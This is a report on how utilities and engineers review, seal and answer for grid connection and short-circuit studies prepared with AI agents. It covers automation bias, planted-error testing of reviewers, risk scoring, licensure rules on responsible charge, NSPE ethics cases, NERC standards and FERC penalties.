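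Dexterity and judgment are hard to separate because engineers acquire much of their judgment while doing routine work. Some evidence suggests that AI help can interfere with this learning. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that structured help from a model can improve trainees' immediate performance, but that its convenience may encourage too much trust and less independent thinking.

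Agents could also teach. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* points out that experienced grid engineers have little time to mentor newcomers. An agent could let trainees explore the grid's behavior before they master the interface of every simulation program, and could suggest other approaches. The second engineer at GKN Aerospace got to know the task and the company's tool while working through the task step by step. But that person was already a practicing engineer, and one successful session is little evidence of what a graduate would retain.

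None of these works followed junior engineers over several years, so the size of the effect in grid planning is unknown. A utility can limit the risk with little extra work by having each junior engineer build perhaps one in ten studies without the agent. Those studies can also serve as an independent check on the agent's versions.

### Ways to organize a review

The simplest protection against automation bias is to have the reviewer work out an answer before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this kind of design reduces over-reliance, though *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that such designs are often less pleasant to use. For the factory, the check takes a few minutes. The reviewer reads the grid's impedance and the generator's data from the original documents, calculates 27.5 kA and only then opens the report. But in the pathology experiment, the experts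 gave up 38 correct judgments even after committing to their own estimates. The reviewer should therefore record the result and settle any difference by finding its cause instead of deferring to the agent.

Recalculating everything would cancel the time saved, so the reviewer has to choose. If a study has *n* results, of which *m* are wrong, and the reviewer recalculates *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

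1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 40 results, two of them wrong, five recalculations find an error only 24% of the time. If a wrong impedance has spoiled 20 of the 40, the chance is 98%, provided the reviewer works from the data sheet and not from the agent's network model. Random samples are thus good at revealing errors in shared data and poor at finding isolated ones. For isolated errors, it makes more sense to recalculate the results closest to a limit, where a small mistake reverses the decision.

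A team can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known mistakes in copies of finished studies and mixing the copies with ordinary work. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer finds 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50–70%. For the catch rate to be usable in the residual-error calculation, the planted errors must be ones that the automatic checks miss. Seeding may also keep reviewers alert when the agent is rarely wrong. The team must track the seeded copies carefully so that none ever reaches a substation.

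A checklist of assumptions helps reviewers catch omissions because it can cover things the report may not mention. It could include whether the study covers the battery while charging, where the transformer impedance came from, and whether the starting file already contained the project. Each answer should refer to a page or a file, because a reviewer can easily tick boxes without looking. These references also make verification easier, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

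A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers read the same report, because they tend to miss the same errors. Giving them different tasks reduces this problem. For example, one reviewer can compare the network model with the data sheets while the other checks the choice of studies.

The extra reviewer could also be a set of language models whose ratings help the human decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians, who received wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1 in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the signal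 from that of the benchmark figure. The errors were also planted, and the three models might have been worse at catching mistakes that language models commonly make.

Approval at intermediate steps lets an engineer catch an error before other work depends on it. In a connection study, the natural points for approval are after the agent edits the network model, after it lists the cases to study, and before it writes the report. At the first of these, the engineer can spot the missing generator in a short list of changes. If the agent instead asks for permission before each of 60 tool calls, the engineer will soon approve them without reading.

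#### A reviewer for each kind of document

A French railway project shows how a company can assign these jobs. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes work at the engineering company CLEARSY on data for the European train control system, such as speed limits and the positions of track transponders. Errors in such data can be dangerous. In 2019, a high-speed train ran through a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h, and French investigators then recommended using formal proof tools when evaluating how such data are validated.

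Claude wrote rules that the data must satisfy, along with programs that convert the data. A solver then tests the data against the rules. People review eight kinds of material, and for each kind Lecomte and Germain name the reviewer, the reference to compare it with and the grounds for rejection. Four of the eight have close counterparts in a connection study:

| Material | Reviewer | Compared with | Grounds for rejection | Counterpart in a connection study |
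|---|---|---|---|---|
| List linking each requirement to a rule | Signaling engineer and specialist in the rule language | The European specifications | A requirement is missing or misread | List of required studies |
| Draft rules | Specialist in the rule language | The requirement and the style guide | The rule is too strict or too loose, or mixes units | Limits and pass criteria |
| Converted data | Engineer responsible for the conversion software | The original database | Values change in the conversion | Network model and data sheets |
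| Reported violations | Specialist in the rule language and signaling engineer | The rule and its requirement | The rule is wrong, not the data | Overloads reported by the agent |

The company already required someone other than the designer to review such material, and it extended this practice to the model's work. The solver finds formal errors, while the reviewer looks for rules that are valid but do not express the requirement. Claude's mistakes included confusing a position along one section of track with a position along the whole line, much like putting an impedance on the wrong base.

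The project also usefully records a verdict of "none", rather than a pass, when a rule has nothing to test. On test data with planted violations, 28 of 42 rules passed, seven failed, each because of a planted violation, and seven got "none". A grid checklist needs the same third verdict, so that a breaker nobody studied does not count as adequate.

Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how much material the reviewers accepted, rejected or sent back. The scheme divides the work clearly, but until they publish those figures, there is no measure of what share of errors the reviewers catch.

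### Matching the depth of review to the consequence

No utility can review everything this thoroughly. Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory recommend basing the amount of human oversight an AI application gets on how serious its errors could be. A program that writes text messages about outages can run on its own, while one that controls a transmission breaker needs human supervision. They warn that wrong decisions in protective relaying could lead to cascading outages.

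The *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of consequence. Documentation support is in the low level. Power-flow and interconnection analyses are in the high level, because an error could lead a utility to approve a plant that overloads equipment or violates voltage limits. The highest level includes systems that change protection settings in real time without human involvement. The workbook does not specifically rate engineering studies of relay settings, but they seem to belong in at least the high level.

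For a closer assessment, the user scores nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and adds up the scores. A total of up to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high. The scores below are invented for two errors in an agent's work, a wrong relay setting and a badly worded sentence in a report summary.

| Kind of harm | Relay setting | Report summary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of supply | 4 | 0 |
| Length of outage | 3 | 0 |
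| Safety | 5 | 0 |
| Equipment damage | 5 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of critical data | 0 | 0 |
| Cost | 4 | 1 |
| Reliability statistics | 3 | 0 |
| Reputation | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 2 |

The relay setting is rated a medium risk, even though it could kill someone, because adding the scores lets the zeros for privacy and data loss offset the fives for safety and equipment. A utility would do better to base the depth of a review on the highest single score.

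In the workbook, Jones and colleagues put the validation of grid models only in the moderate group, partly because engineers normally review the results before anyone uses them. If a utility used that rating to justify a lighter review, it would remove part of the reason for the rating. The consequence of an error should therefore be scored as if nobody had caught it.

In a suitable review of the relay setting, one engineer would calculate it from the original data without seeing the agent's value. A second engineer would check that the relay coordinates with neighboring relays, and the approver would see both results before anyone loads the setting. For the summary, one reader can compare the figures with the solver's output.

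However, a summary can deserve more attention than its score suggests. If it omits the remaining line's overload of 121% and the approver reads nothing else, the utility may connect the 100 MW battery without the necessary reinforcement. The reviewer should therefore check the summary's list of violations and assumptions as carefully as the study itself, and can spend less time on the wording.

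## What an engineer's signature asserts

A utility can let almost anyone approve a study for its own use, but in the United States only a licensed engineer may put a professional seal on one. An engineer who seals a study vouches for how they supervised the work as well as for the result. Sealing an agent's study without supervising the work may therefore break the law, even if every number is right.

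### Licenses, seals and responsible charge

US states license engineers through their own boards. The boards are members of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes a model law that each state can adopt or change. According to NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), an applicant must have good character, an acceptable education, experience and five references, and must pass exams. The model law counts planning, studies and designs as engineering if they could affect public safety, so a connection study would normally count.

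A seal is a stamp or image that an engineer applies to a document. In June 2026, an NCEES committee proposed a definition under which the seal represents that the engineer "is in responsible control of the sealed document."

NCEES's model rules also require a digital signature to be under the engineer's sole control and to become invalid if anyone changes the document. This protects a sealed study against later edits, such as someone raising a breaker's rating, but not against an impedance that was wrong when the engineer signed. The sole-control requirement suggests that an AI agent should never hold the engineer's signing credentials.

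The legal term for the required supervision is responsible charge, which the model law defines as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes this to mean that the engineer is actively engaged from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. NSPE adds that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not enough.

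States word the requirement differently. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work. Montana's *Standards of Responsible Charge for Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors* link responsible charge to the engineer's degree of control and to the decisions only a professional engineer may make or supervise.

Even a careful reviewer can miss what a finished study left out, which supports NSPE's rule against after-the-fact review. Suppose an agent studies the 100 MW battery but never while it is charging. An engineer who receives the finished study could recalculate every number and find them all correct without noticing that the charging case is missing. An engineer who had helped choose the cases would be more likely to notice.

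### North Carolina's guidelines

North Carolina has the most demanding of the US guidance described here. Its licensing board approved the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) on 16 July 2025. They apply whether AI assists with the work or produces the final product. The table's right-hand column applies each requirement to an agent that prepares the battery's connection study.

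| What the engineer must do | What it could mean for the battery study |
|---|---|
| Exercise direct control, with the authority to change, reject or approve work in progress | Examine the edited network model before the agent runs any study on it |
| Oversee all data inputs and know of every change to them | Prevent the agent from filling in a missing transformer impedance on its own |
| Know the project's scope, needs and limitations, and be able to answer questions about the decisions | Explain why the study includes a mild spring night with the battery charging |
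| Be able to reproduce the output independently of any AI program | Build the same case and run it in PSS/E without the agent |
| Use AI only within an established area of competence | Not rely on an agent for an EMT study without knowing how to do one |
| Keep records of inputs, outputs, processing methods and validation | Keep the agent's full log and the results of any tests of the agent |

The guidelines rest on a binding rule about responsible charge, which the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors amended in 2024. The board (2024) explained that the new version removes the word "employee" from the wording on supervision and describes in more detail how an engineer exercises responsible charge. This makes the rule easier to apply to work by a contractor or a piece of software. According to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise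 "Responsible charge" have changed*, engineers must now also keep records of how they met this duty.

In *Rules of Professional Conduct*, Evans (2026), the board's assistant executive director, tells engineers that they bear the burden of proving responsible charge. If an engineer can produce only a finished report and a signature, the board does not have to prove that nobody supervised the agent. The guidelines require reproducing the work without AI, but Evans's summary of the binding rule does not mention this requirement.

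It is hard for an engineer to oversee *all* of an agent's data inputs. A conventional program receives its data before it starts, while an agent collects more as it works. A long study could produce hundreds of tool results, too many for an engineer to approve each one in advance. The engineer can still decide which files and databases the agent may read, and check the log afterwards.

Under the guidelines, engineers should also give AI systems only data that a licensed engineer has verified as accurate and complete. Taken literally, this would stop an engineer from asking an agent whether an application is complete, which is one of the safer uses of a language model. It would also rule out many plant models, because a planning engineer usually can't inspect the inverter to confirm that its settings match the model. A workable version would let the agent read unverified data but require the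 engineer either to verify any data used in the sealed study or to disclose that it came from the owner and was not verified.

### Florida, Canada and other regulators

Florida applies its existing law without a separate test for AI. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the director of the state's engineering board, writes that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. AI can assist but can't replace the engineer's judgment. Raybon also asks, but doesn't answer, whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's output.

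When a team in another state or country does the drafting or analysis, a Florida-licensed engineer still has to review, oversee and seal the final work. A similar approach to AI agents would require the engineer to oversee the work but not to be able to reproduce it. However, Raybon's column is not a rule, and in the same newsletter the board's chair asked readers which professional standards the board should add to its rules.

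NCEES's position on AI falls between those of the two states. Its *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) calls for independent checks before anyone uses an AI output, and for clear records of methods, data sources and assumptions. It also urges state boards to write their own specific guidelines or rules. An independent check requires less of the engineer than North Carolina does, because an engineer could check a reinforcement plan by running a contingency analysis on it without being able to produce the plan.

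Canadian provincial regulators have also started from engineers' existing duties. *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells engineers who use AI that they must still meet their ethical and professional obligations. Ontario's regulator adopted Engineers and Geoscientists BC's advisory, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), as a guideline, but reminded engineers to follow Ontario's own statutes and code of ethics. *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from PEGNL in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "confident" as well as responsible use of AI and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate uses.

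In Alberta, APEGA's *Practice Notices* prohibit relying on an unlicensed person's translation of an authenticated engineering document. A licensed engineer who is fluent in the language and competent in the subject must translate and authenticate it. The notice was not written about grid studies, but its reasoning bears on summarizing, a common use of language models. If an agent condenses a sealed 80-page study into two pages, the original seal should not carry over to the summary, because the agent might leave out the remaining line's overload of 121%.

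Regulators will also have to decide what to investigate when someone complains about AI-assisted work. In the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*, Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, proposes that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it correctly and with proper oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. Cornett recommends using AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and summaries before using it on anything an engineer will seal.

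Engineers are accountable for work that carries their seal, whether or not they used AI. In the April 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*, Mississippi's board director, Gilmore, asks if that accountability is enough. The threat of losing a license gives an engineer a reason to check the work, but not the time or the data sheet needed to find a wrong impedance.

### An engineer who used AI for a report and a design

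NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these principles to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which concerns groundwater rather than electricity. A client hired Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, to write a report on a contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure.

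Engineer A was technically strong but less confident about writing, and had relied on a mentor who had recently retired. Engineer A therefore had one AI program draft the report and another generate the design documents. The design tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for copied wording. The client found the introduction exceptionally polished but thought the report read as if two people had written it. Engineer A gave the design documents only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in them, and they lacked safety features that local regulations required.

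| Question | The Board's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Was it ethical to use AI for the report? | Partly. The checking was adequate, but Engineer A shared the client's private information without permission and did not include the necessary technical citations |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the design documents? | The use of AI was not unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them |
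| Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? | No, unless the contract required it, though the Board favors transparency when AI plays a substantial role |

The Board reached different verdicts mainly because of how Engineer A supervised each piece of work. Engineer A was competent in the report's subject, gathered the information, refined the prompts and checked the facts, much as one would with an intern's draft. The Board concluded that the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control, but it treated the errors the client found in the designs as evidence of inadequate review.

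AI produced the first drafts of both the report and the designs, and Engineer A reviewed both afterwards. If a thorough review was enough for the report, it might have been enough for the designs too, and the Board's reasoning does not settle this. But the Board also repeats NSPE's position that review without involvement in the design is not responsible charge. It expects the engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the AI, as they would for an intern, then challenge its recommendations and understand the results. An engineer who wants to seal an agent's connection study would be safer following this stricter standard.

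For confidentiality, whether a program is open source matters less than whether it runs on the user's own closed system or sends the client's data to an outside provider. The Board's view needs qualifying because it compares uploading the data to an "open-source interface" with placing it in the public domain.

In its discussion, the Board treats AI as having shaped the documents so much that Engineer A should have disclosed it, under the duty to give credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, however, the Board finds no obligation to disclose. For a connection study, disclosure would also have a practical use, because the next engineer would know to look for the kinds of errors that agents make.

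The ethics board does not license engineers, so its opinion is not a state ruling. NSPE is still working on its guidance. According to NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), a workgroup is consulting engineering firms, insurers, academics and lawyers about the risks.

### Why sign a solver's results but not a language model's?

A power flow on a network of 10,000 buses involves about 20,000 equations. Even checking a finished solution by hand, at one minute per equation, would take 333 hours. No engineer checks the equations this way before signing such a study, and engineers sign them routinely. If they can rely on software such as PSS/E for calculations they could never do themselves, it is not obvious why they can't rely on a language model in the same way.

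North Carolina's guidelines avoid part of this problem because they require independence from AI programs but still allow other software. An engineer who can build the case and run it in an ordinary solver can reproduce the power flow. The engineer only has to be able to reproduce it, and so doesn't have to do every study twice.

The requirement that an engineer be able to reproduce the output is harder to interpret for a design. Suppose an agent searches thousands of combinations and finds a cheap set of reinforcements. An engineer can confirm with a solver that the plan clears the overloads, but might never have found it alone. If reproducing the output means finding the same plan, the guidelines would rule out some of the most useful searches. It makes more sense to ask the engineer to reproduce the calculations that justify the plan.

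NSPE's ethics board held engineers to a similar standard when conventional design software was new. In Case 90-6, the board decided that engineers could ethically seal documents produced with computer-aided drafting and design, whether they did the work themselves or directed others. But it expected them to have the training to use such a system and to know its limitations. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, then offered to design and build facilities without any experience in that field. The board found this unethical.

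One argument for treating solvers differently is that engineers can validate them and get the same answer every time. Validation is especially strong for a power flow because a simple program can put the voltages back into the equations and measure the mismatch. This test would work even if a language model had supplied the voltages. The choice of study has no equivalent test, since the equations still balance when an agent leaves out the factory's generator.

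Repeatability is a weaker argument, since a solver given a wrong impedance will produce the same wrong answer every time. It is useful mainly because a test of a fixed solver version remains valid the following week. A hosted language model offers less assurance because its results can vary widely even with the same prompt, as Yang and Wang found. A utility can reduce this variation by running a fixed model on its own machines, but it would still need to test that model.

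Solvers also have better-known limits. An engineer knows that a DC power flow ignores voltage differences, so it can't show whether a voltage is too low. An agent's mistakes are less predictable, because a small change in the wording of a request can matter. But this difference is one of degree. Pandapower ignored an option for a DC calculation without reporting an error, and manufacturers often supply inverter models whose code the engineer can't inspect. Engineers already sign dynamic studies that depend on such models, many of which don't match the plants. It would be inconsistent for the profession to require complete transparency for language models while accepting much less from inverter manufacturers.

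The most convincing difference between PSS/E and an agent is who chooses the assumptions. An agent may decide which bus the battery connects to, whether to study it charging, and what to do about a missing impedance, all of which PSS/E leaves to its user. Responsible charge is meant to keep these decisions under an engineer's control, and even a perfect solver does not correct them when they are wrong.

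Engineers delegate such decisions to junior colleagues, and NSPE allows this under supervision. An engineer could arguably delegate them to an agent on similar terms, by setting the constraints first and questioning the choices before accepting them. The agent's speed makes this difficult. A junior engineer might finish one study a week, which leaves time for discussion, whereas an agent could finish dozens. If supervising engineers have to take part in each study from start to finish, they can seal only as many studies as they have time for, however fast the agent works.

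The comparison with conventional software therefore holds for some ways of using an agent but not for others:

| Arrangement | Who decides what to study | Closest comparison | Likely result under NSPE's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer lists the cases and changes, and the agent runs them | The engineer | A script that runs a solver | Acceptable if the engineer checks that the agent ran what was requested |
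| The agent proposes cases and changes, and the engineer questions and approves them before any study runs | The engineer, using the agent's proposals | A junior engineer under supervision | Probably acceptable if the engineer stays involved until the end |
| The agent works alone from application to report, and the engineer then reads and seals it | The agent | A finished study from a stranger | Not acceptable, even if the study is correct |

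### Where the seal does not reach

Many of the people who run grid studies don't need a license. Some US states have an industrial exemption, which covers employees working on their own company's products or systems. California's exemption includes public utilities and their employees, but not civil engineering. An unlicensed employee of a California utility can therefore prepare a short-circuit study for the company's own grid, with or without an agent. A consultant who offers the same study to outside clients generally can't use the exemption.

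A gas accident in Massachusetts showed the risk of exempting such work from licensing requirements. In September 2018, a utility's crews took an old gas main out of service, but the work plan overlooked pressure-sensing lines still attached to it. As pressure in the old main fell, the control equipment pushed too much gas into the live system. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person. No licensed professional engineer had reviewed the plan, and state law did not require it. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended ending the exemption for gas projects, and Massachusetts changed its law. A licensed engineer could also have missed the sensing lines, but a required review would at least have made a named person responsible for checking for them.

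A study may never receive a seal even when no exemption applies. CSI (2024), a construction-industry association, notes that state laws typically require seals only on certain documents, but require a licensed professional in responsible charge of all work that counts as professional practice. Maryland's definition of engineering, published by Counsel Stack, expressly includes evaluation and planning for a public or private utility. A licensed engineer who prepares an unsealed study may therefore have the same duty to supervise the agent. But without a seal, people outside the company may be unable to tell which engineer was in charge, or whether there was one.

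One connection project can combine sealed and unsealed work. Suppose a utility employee uses an agent for the factory's short-circuit study, and the agent leaves out the new generator. The utility sends the factory's consultant an unsealed report with a fault current of 24.2 kA. The consultant uses that figure to design the switchgear with 25 kA breakers, then seals the drawings. The consultant was in responsible charge of the drawings but never supervised the agent. A reader who sees the seal could easily assume that a licensed engineer was also in responsible charge of the short-circuit study.

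In North Carolina, two or more professionals may certify the same work if each notes under the seal which part they are responsible for, as Evans explains. The consultant could seal the switchgear design and name the utility's study as the source of the fault current, while a licensed engineer at the utility seals the study. This would work only if that engineer had supervised the study.

There is also a gap in accountability for the people who build the agent. NSPE says in its position statement on AI that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. In grid studies, this could include the software company that writes an agent's procedures as well as the engineer who uses the agent. This is a proposal to widen licensing, and a state would have to change its law to make it binding.

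Licensing boards also depend heavily on complaints. In the year to June 2025, Florida's board processed 192 complaints about engineering practice and issued 17 final orders, according to the newsletter that carried Raybon's column. In North Carolina, members of the public brought 47% of engineering cases and other engineers brought 21%, Evans reports. A homeowner can see a cracked foundation and complain, but hardly anyone outside the utility would see that an agent had omitted a generator from a fault study. The breakers would work normally until a severe enough fault occurred.

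## Who answers when a study is wrong

Suppose a severe fault occurs at the factory. The current reaches 27.5 kA, a breaker rated for 25 kA fails to interrupt it, and the switchgear burns. Investigators find that the utility's agent left the new generator out of the short-circuit study. Accountability then involves four separate questions: who did the work, who has to explain it, who owes compensation, and whom a regulator or licensing board can punish.

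The agent did much of the work, but it has no license to lose and no money to pay. It can produce an explanation on request, though a language model writes such an explanation afresh, and the text may not match what happened. The other three questions therefore concern people and companies. In the United States, the answers are roughly these:

| Party | Part in the work | What it has to explain | Compensation | Penalty |
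|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing engineer | Supervises and accepts the study | How they supervised it and why they accepted it | Possible if careless, though an employer usually pays for its employees' mistakes | A licensing board can discipline a licensed engineer |
| Utility | Runs the agent and issues the study | Which grid it studied, with which data | Possible, within the limits of its contracts and terms of service | Reliability penalties where the standards apply, and action by state regulators |
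| Applicant | Supplies the plant's data and computer model | Where the values came from | Possible if the data were wrong | Reliability penalties only if it is a registered entity |
| Tool vendor | Builds the agent's software and procedures | Whatever its contract requires | Usually capped by the license | None under the reliability standards |
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Rarely anything about one study | Unlikely, since it may have no contract with the utility | None under the reliability standards |

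A utility may be unable to explain a study when it has to. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgment about AI of every kind, but a utility in that position could not tell a factory, for example, whether an AI agent had overlooked a generator or an engineer had removed it.

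### Duties under the reliability standards

NERC's mandatory standards bind registered entities, which FERC describes as the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system that are responsible for specified reliability functions. A company can have several functions, such as transmission planner and transmission owner, and each brings its own duties. Penalties for breaking a standard can exceed $1 million per violation per day, although most are far smaller. NERC also publishes guidelines, which are not binding, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains.

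Six standards matter most for the studies discussed here:

| Standard | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| TPL-001, planning | Transmission planners and planning coordinators | Assess the future grid every year, including whether breakers can interrupt the faults they will face |
| FAC-002, connection studies | The same planners, with the cooperation of those seeking to connect | Study the effect of new facilities on reliability and document the assumptions |
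| MOD-032, model data | Owners of plants and lines, and the planners who collect the data | Supply data for power-flow, dynamic and short-circuit studies, and correct or justify data that a planner questions |
| MOD-026-2, plant models | Mainly generator and transmission owners | Verify that dynamic models match the equipment |
| MOD-033-3, grid-wide models | Planning coordinators | Compare the model with the recorded behavior of the real grid |
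| PRC-027, protection coordination | Owners of protection systems | Follow a set process for relay settings, which includes reviewing the short-circuit data and the settings |

Two of these standards are changing. MOD-033-3 took effect on 1 October 2026, together with new rules on how inverter-based plants ride through disturbances, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees compliance in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic regions. In July, PJM (2026) listed MOD-026-2 among the standards on which NERC was offering advice sessions before their mandatory dates.

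With the 100 MW battery connected, the fault current at the 138 kV substation rises from 39.7 to 40.2 kA, but the breakers can interrupt only 40 kA. TPL-001 requires planners to include planned generation in the short-circuit model when they check breakers. If an agent left out the battery and nobody noticed, the planner would find it hard to show that it had met this requirement, and saying that software had prepared the file would not help.

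PRC-027 would probably not catch the mistake. It lets an owner wait to recheck relay coordination until the fault current at a bus has changed by at least 15% from a baseline. The battery changes it by 1.3%, which hardly affects the relays but is enough to overload the breakers.

The factory's breakers operate at 10.5 kV, and NERC's standards apply, with some exceptions, to equipment at 100 kV and above. Nobody would therefore face a NERC penalty for the omission that burned the switchgear, although a worker standing next to it is in as much danger as one at a 138 kV substation. At 10.5 kV, the constraints come from state regulators, safety law, contracts and the courts.

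#### When software prepares the work

The six standards specify which entity must have the study and what the study must cover. None of them has a different rule for work that software prepares. FERC describes the cybersecurity standards as results-based, meaning that they leave the choice of technology and method to the entity. The planning standards also don't specify which tools a planner may use.

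In *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, Schlottmann takes the same view from the perspective of NAES, a compliance contractor. He writes that AI changes how an entity may support and document its compliance, but not its basic obligations. He recommends keeping an inventory of AI tools, with test records, version histories and proof of what a person reviewed before anyone relied on an output. He presents this as his own advice, not a separate AI standard.

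An auditor can't insist on such records either. NERC publishes worksheets that describe the types of evidence an entity may use, but ReliabilityFirst stresses that they don't require specific evidence or a single approach. A utility could pass an audit with a dated study, a list of assumptions and a results table. The agent would have produced all of these whether or not it had included the battery. Passing shows that the utility did the required kind of study, but it is much weaker evidence that the study was right.

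The worksheets can be wrong too. In February 2026, a correction to the worksheet for TPL-008-1, the standard on planning for extreme heat and cold, removed transmission planners from the first requirement. ReliabilityFirst told utilities in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter April 2026* (2026) that the correction was a mistake and that NERC had reversed it. The planners' duty had never changed, so an agent that looked up a transmission planner's obligations in the worksheet before the reversal would have cited an official document and given the wrong answer.

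#### What NERC has said about AI

NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning concerns real-time operations, in which an operator may have only minutes to act on a recommendation. Its advice is hard to apply to a planning study, which an engineer can put aside for a day and recalculate.

NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* mention planning. NERC sent them to the US energy department, which had asked, under an executive order of October 2023, how AI could improve the grid. The comments focus on potential benefits. According to Schlottmann, they also commit NERC to monitoring the risks and suggest that AI could help auditors review compliance evidence. If auditors use AI this way, a language model may check whether another language model's study meets FAC-002, and both could miss the same problem.

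Texas RE, the regional body that oversees compliance in most of Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a March talk for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) called AI a tool, not a replacement for engineers, and advised companies to fit it into NERC's existing frameworks. One of his teaching examples shows why a person still has to check what the tool did not flag. A small machine-learning model sorted 45 buses on a distribution grid into normal and at risk of bad voltage. It classified 84% of them correctly but missed five of the 21 at risk.

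Much of NERC's recent work related to AI concerns the data centers that run it, which matters for the applicant's share of responsibility. In April, NERC (2026) drafted a Level 3 alert on the modeling, study and protection of computational loads. Its actions are for registered entities because data center owners are not registered. If a data center supplies a bad model of its own behavior, NERC can ask the utility why it used the model but has no authority over the company that wrote it. In September, PJM (2026) reported that NERC was proposing two new types of registered entity, the computational load owner and the computational load operator, which would narrow that gap.

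### Penalties for late studies

FERC's Order No. 2023, issued in July 2023, penalizes transmission providers for finishing connection studies late. Before it, they only had to make reasonable efforts to meet their deadlines. The order has them study projects in groups, called clusters, and allows 150 days for a cluster study. The penalties are:

| Late study | Penalty per business day |
|---|---|
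| Cluster study | $1,000 |
| Restudy of a cluster | $2,000 |
| Study by a neighboring grid that the project affects | $2,000 |
| Facilities study, which designs and prices the required works | $2,500 |

A provider pays no penalty for a study that is up to ten business days late. After that, the penalty counts from the first late day, so a cluster study that is eleven business days late costs the provider $11,000. The penalty can't exceed the developers' study deposits, and the money goes to the developers who were still waiting. If every developer in the cluster agrees, the provider gets 30 more business days to finish. The provider can also ask FERC to waive a penalty for good cause. No penalty applies until a provider's third cluster cycle under the new rules.

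There is no corresponding penalty for a study that is on time but wrong. This seems a bad incentive, though how bad depends on the amounts. In the earlier review example, each business day of delay would give the two engineers time for two thorough reviews, at a penalty of $1,000. That is far less than the cost of a destroyed breaker, and the ten penalty-free days alone would allow 20 reviews. A utility that weighed only these sums would take the extra time.

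But managers also weigh the fact that late studies are public and draw complaints from developers, while a wrong breaker rating may stay hidden for years. The pressure to finish on time is worst near the end of a study. An engineer who finds on day 148 that a battery is missing from the network model has to correct the model, rerun the studies and perhaps redo the cost shares of every project in the cluster. Faced with that much rework, colleagues will be tempted to ask whether a difference of half a kiloampere matters.

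Nobody has measured whether the order has made reviews worse, and it may improve them in some ways and harm them in others. A utility that uses an agent to prepare cases in the first month could have more time for review than before. It loses that benefit if it uses the agent to start later or to take on more work with the same staff. A simple safeguard is to fix the review period at the outset and not let delays in preparation shorten it.

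### New York, Britain and the European Union

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York order of 17 September 2026 gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures. The state's Public Service Commission will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration and brittleness. Utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

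An agent that prepares connection studies would almost certainly belong on the list. The order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, and a recommended breaker rating influences a substation. The commission also pointed to National Grid's use of GridCARE, a system that helps free up connection capacity for large loads.

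An inventory shows the commission that a tool exists and who is supposed to control it, but it would not have shown that the agent left out the factory's generator. For that, the commission would need results, such as how many planted errors a utility's reviewers find. It could ask for them in a later round.

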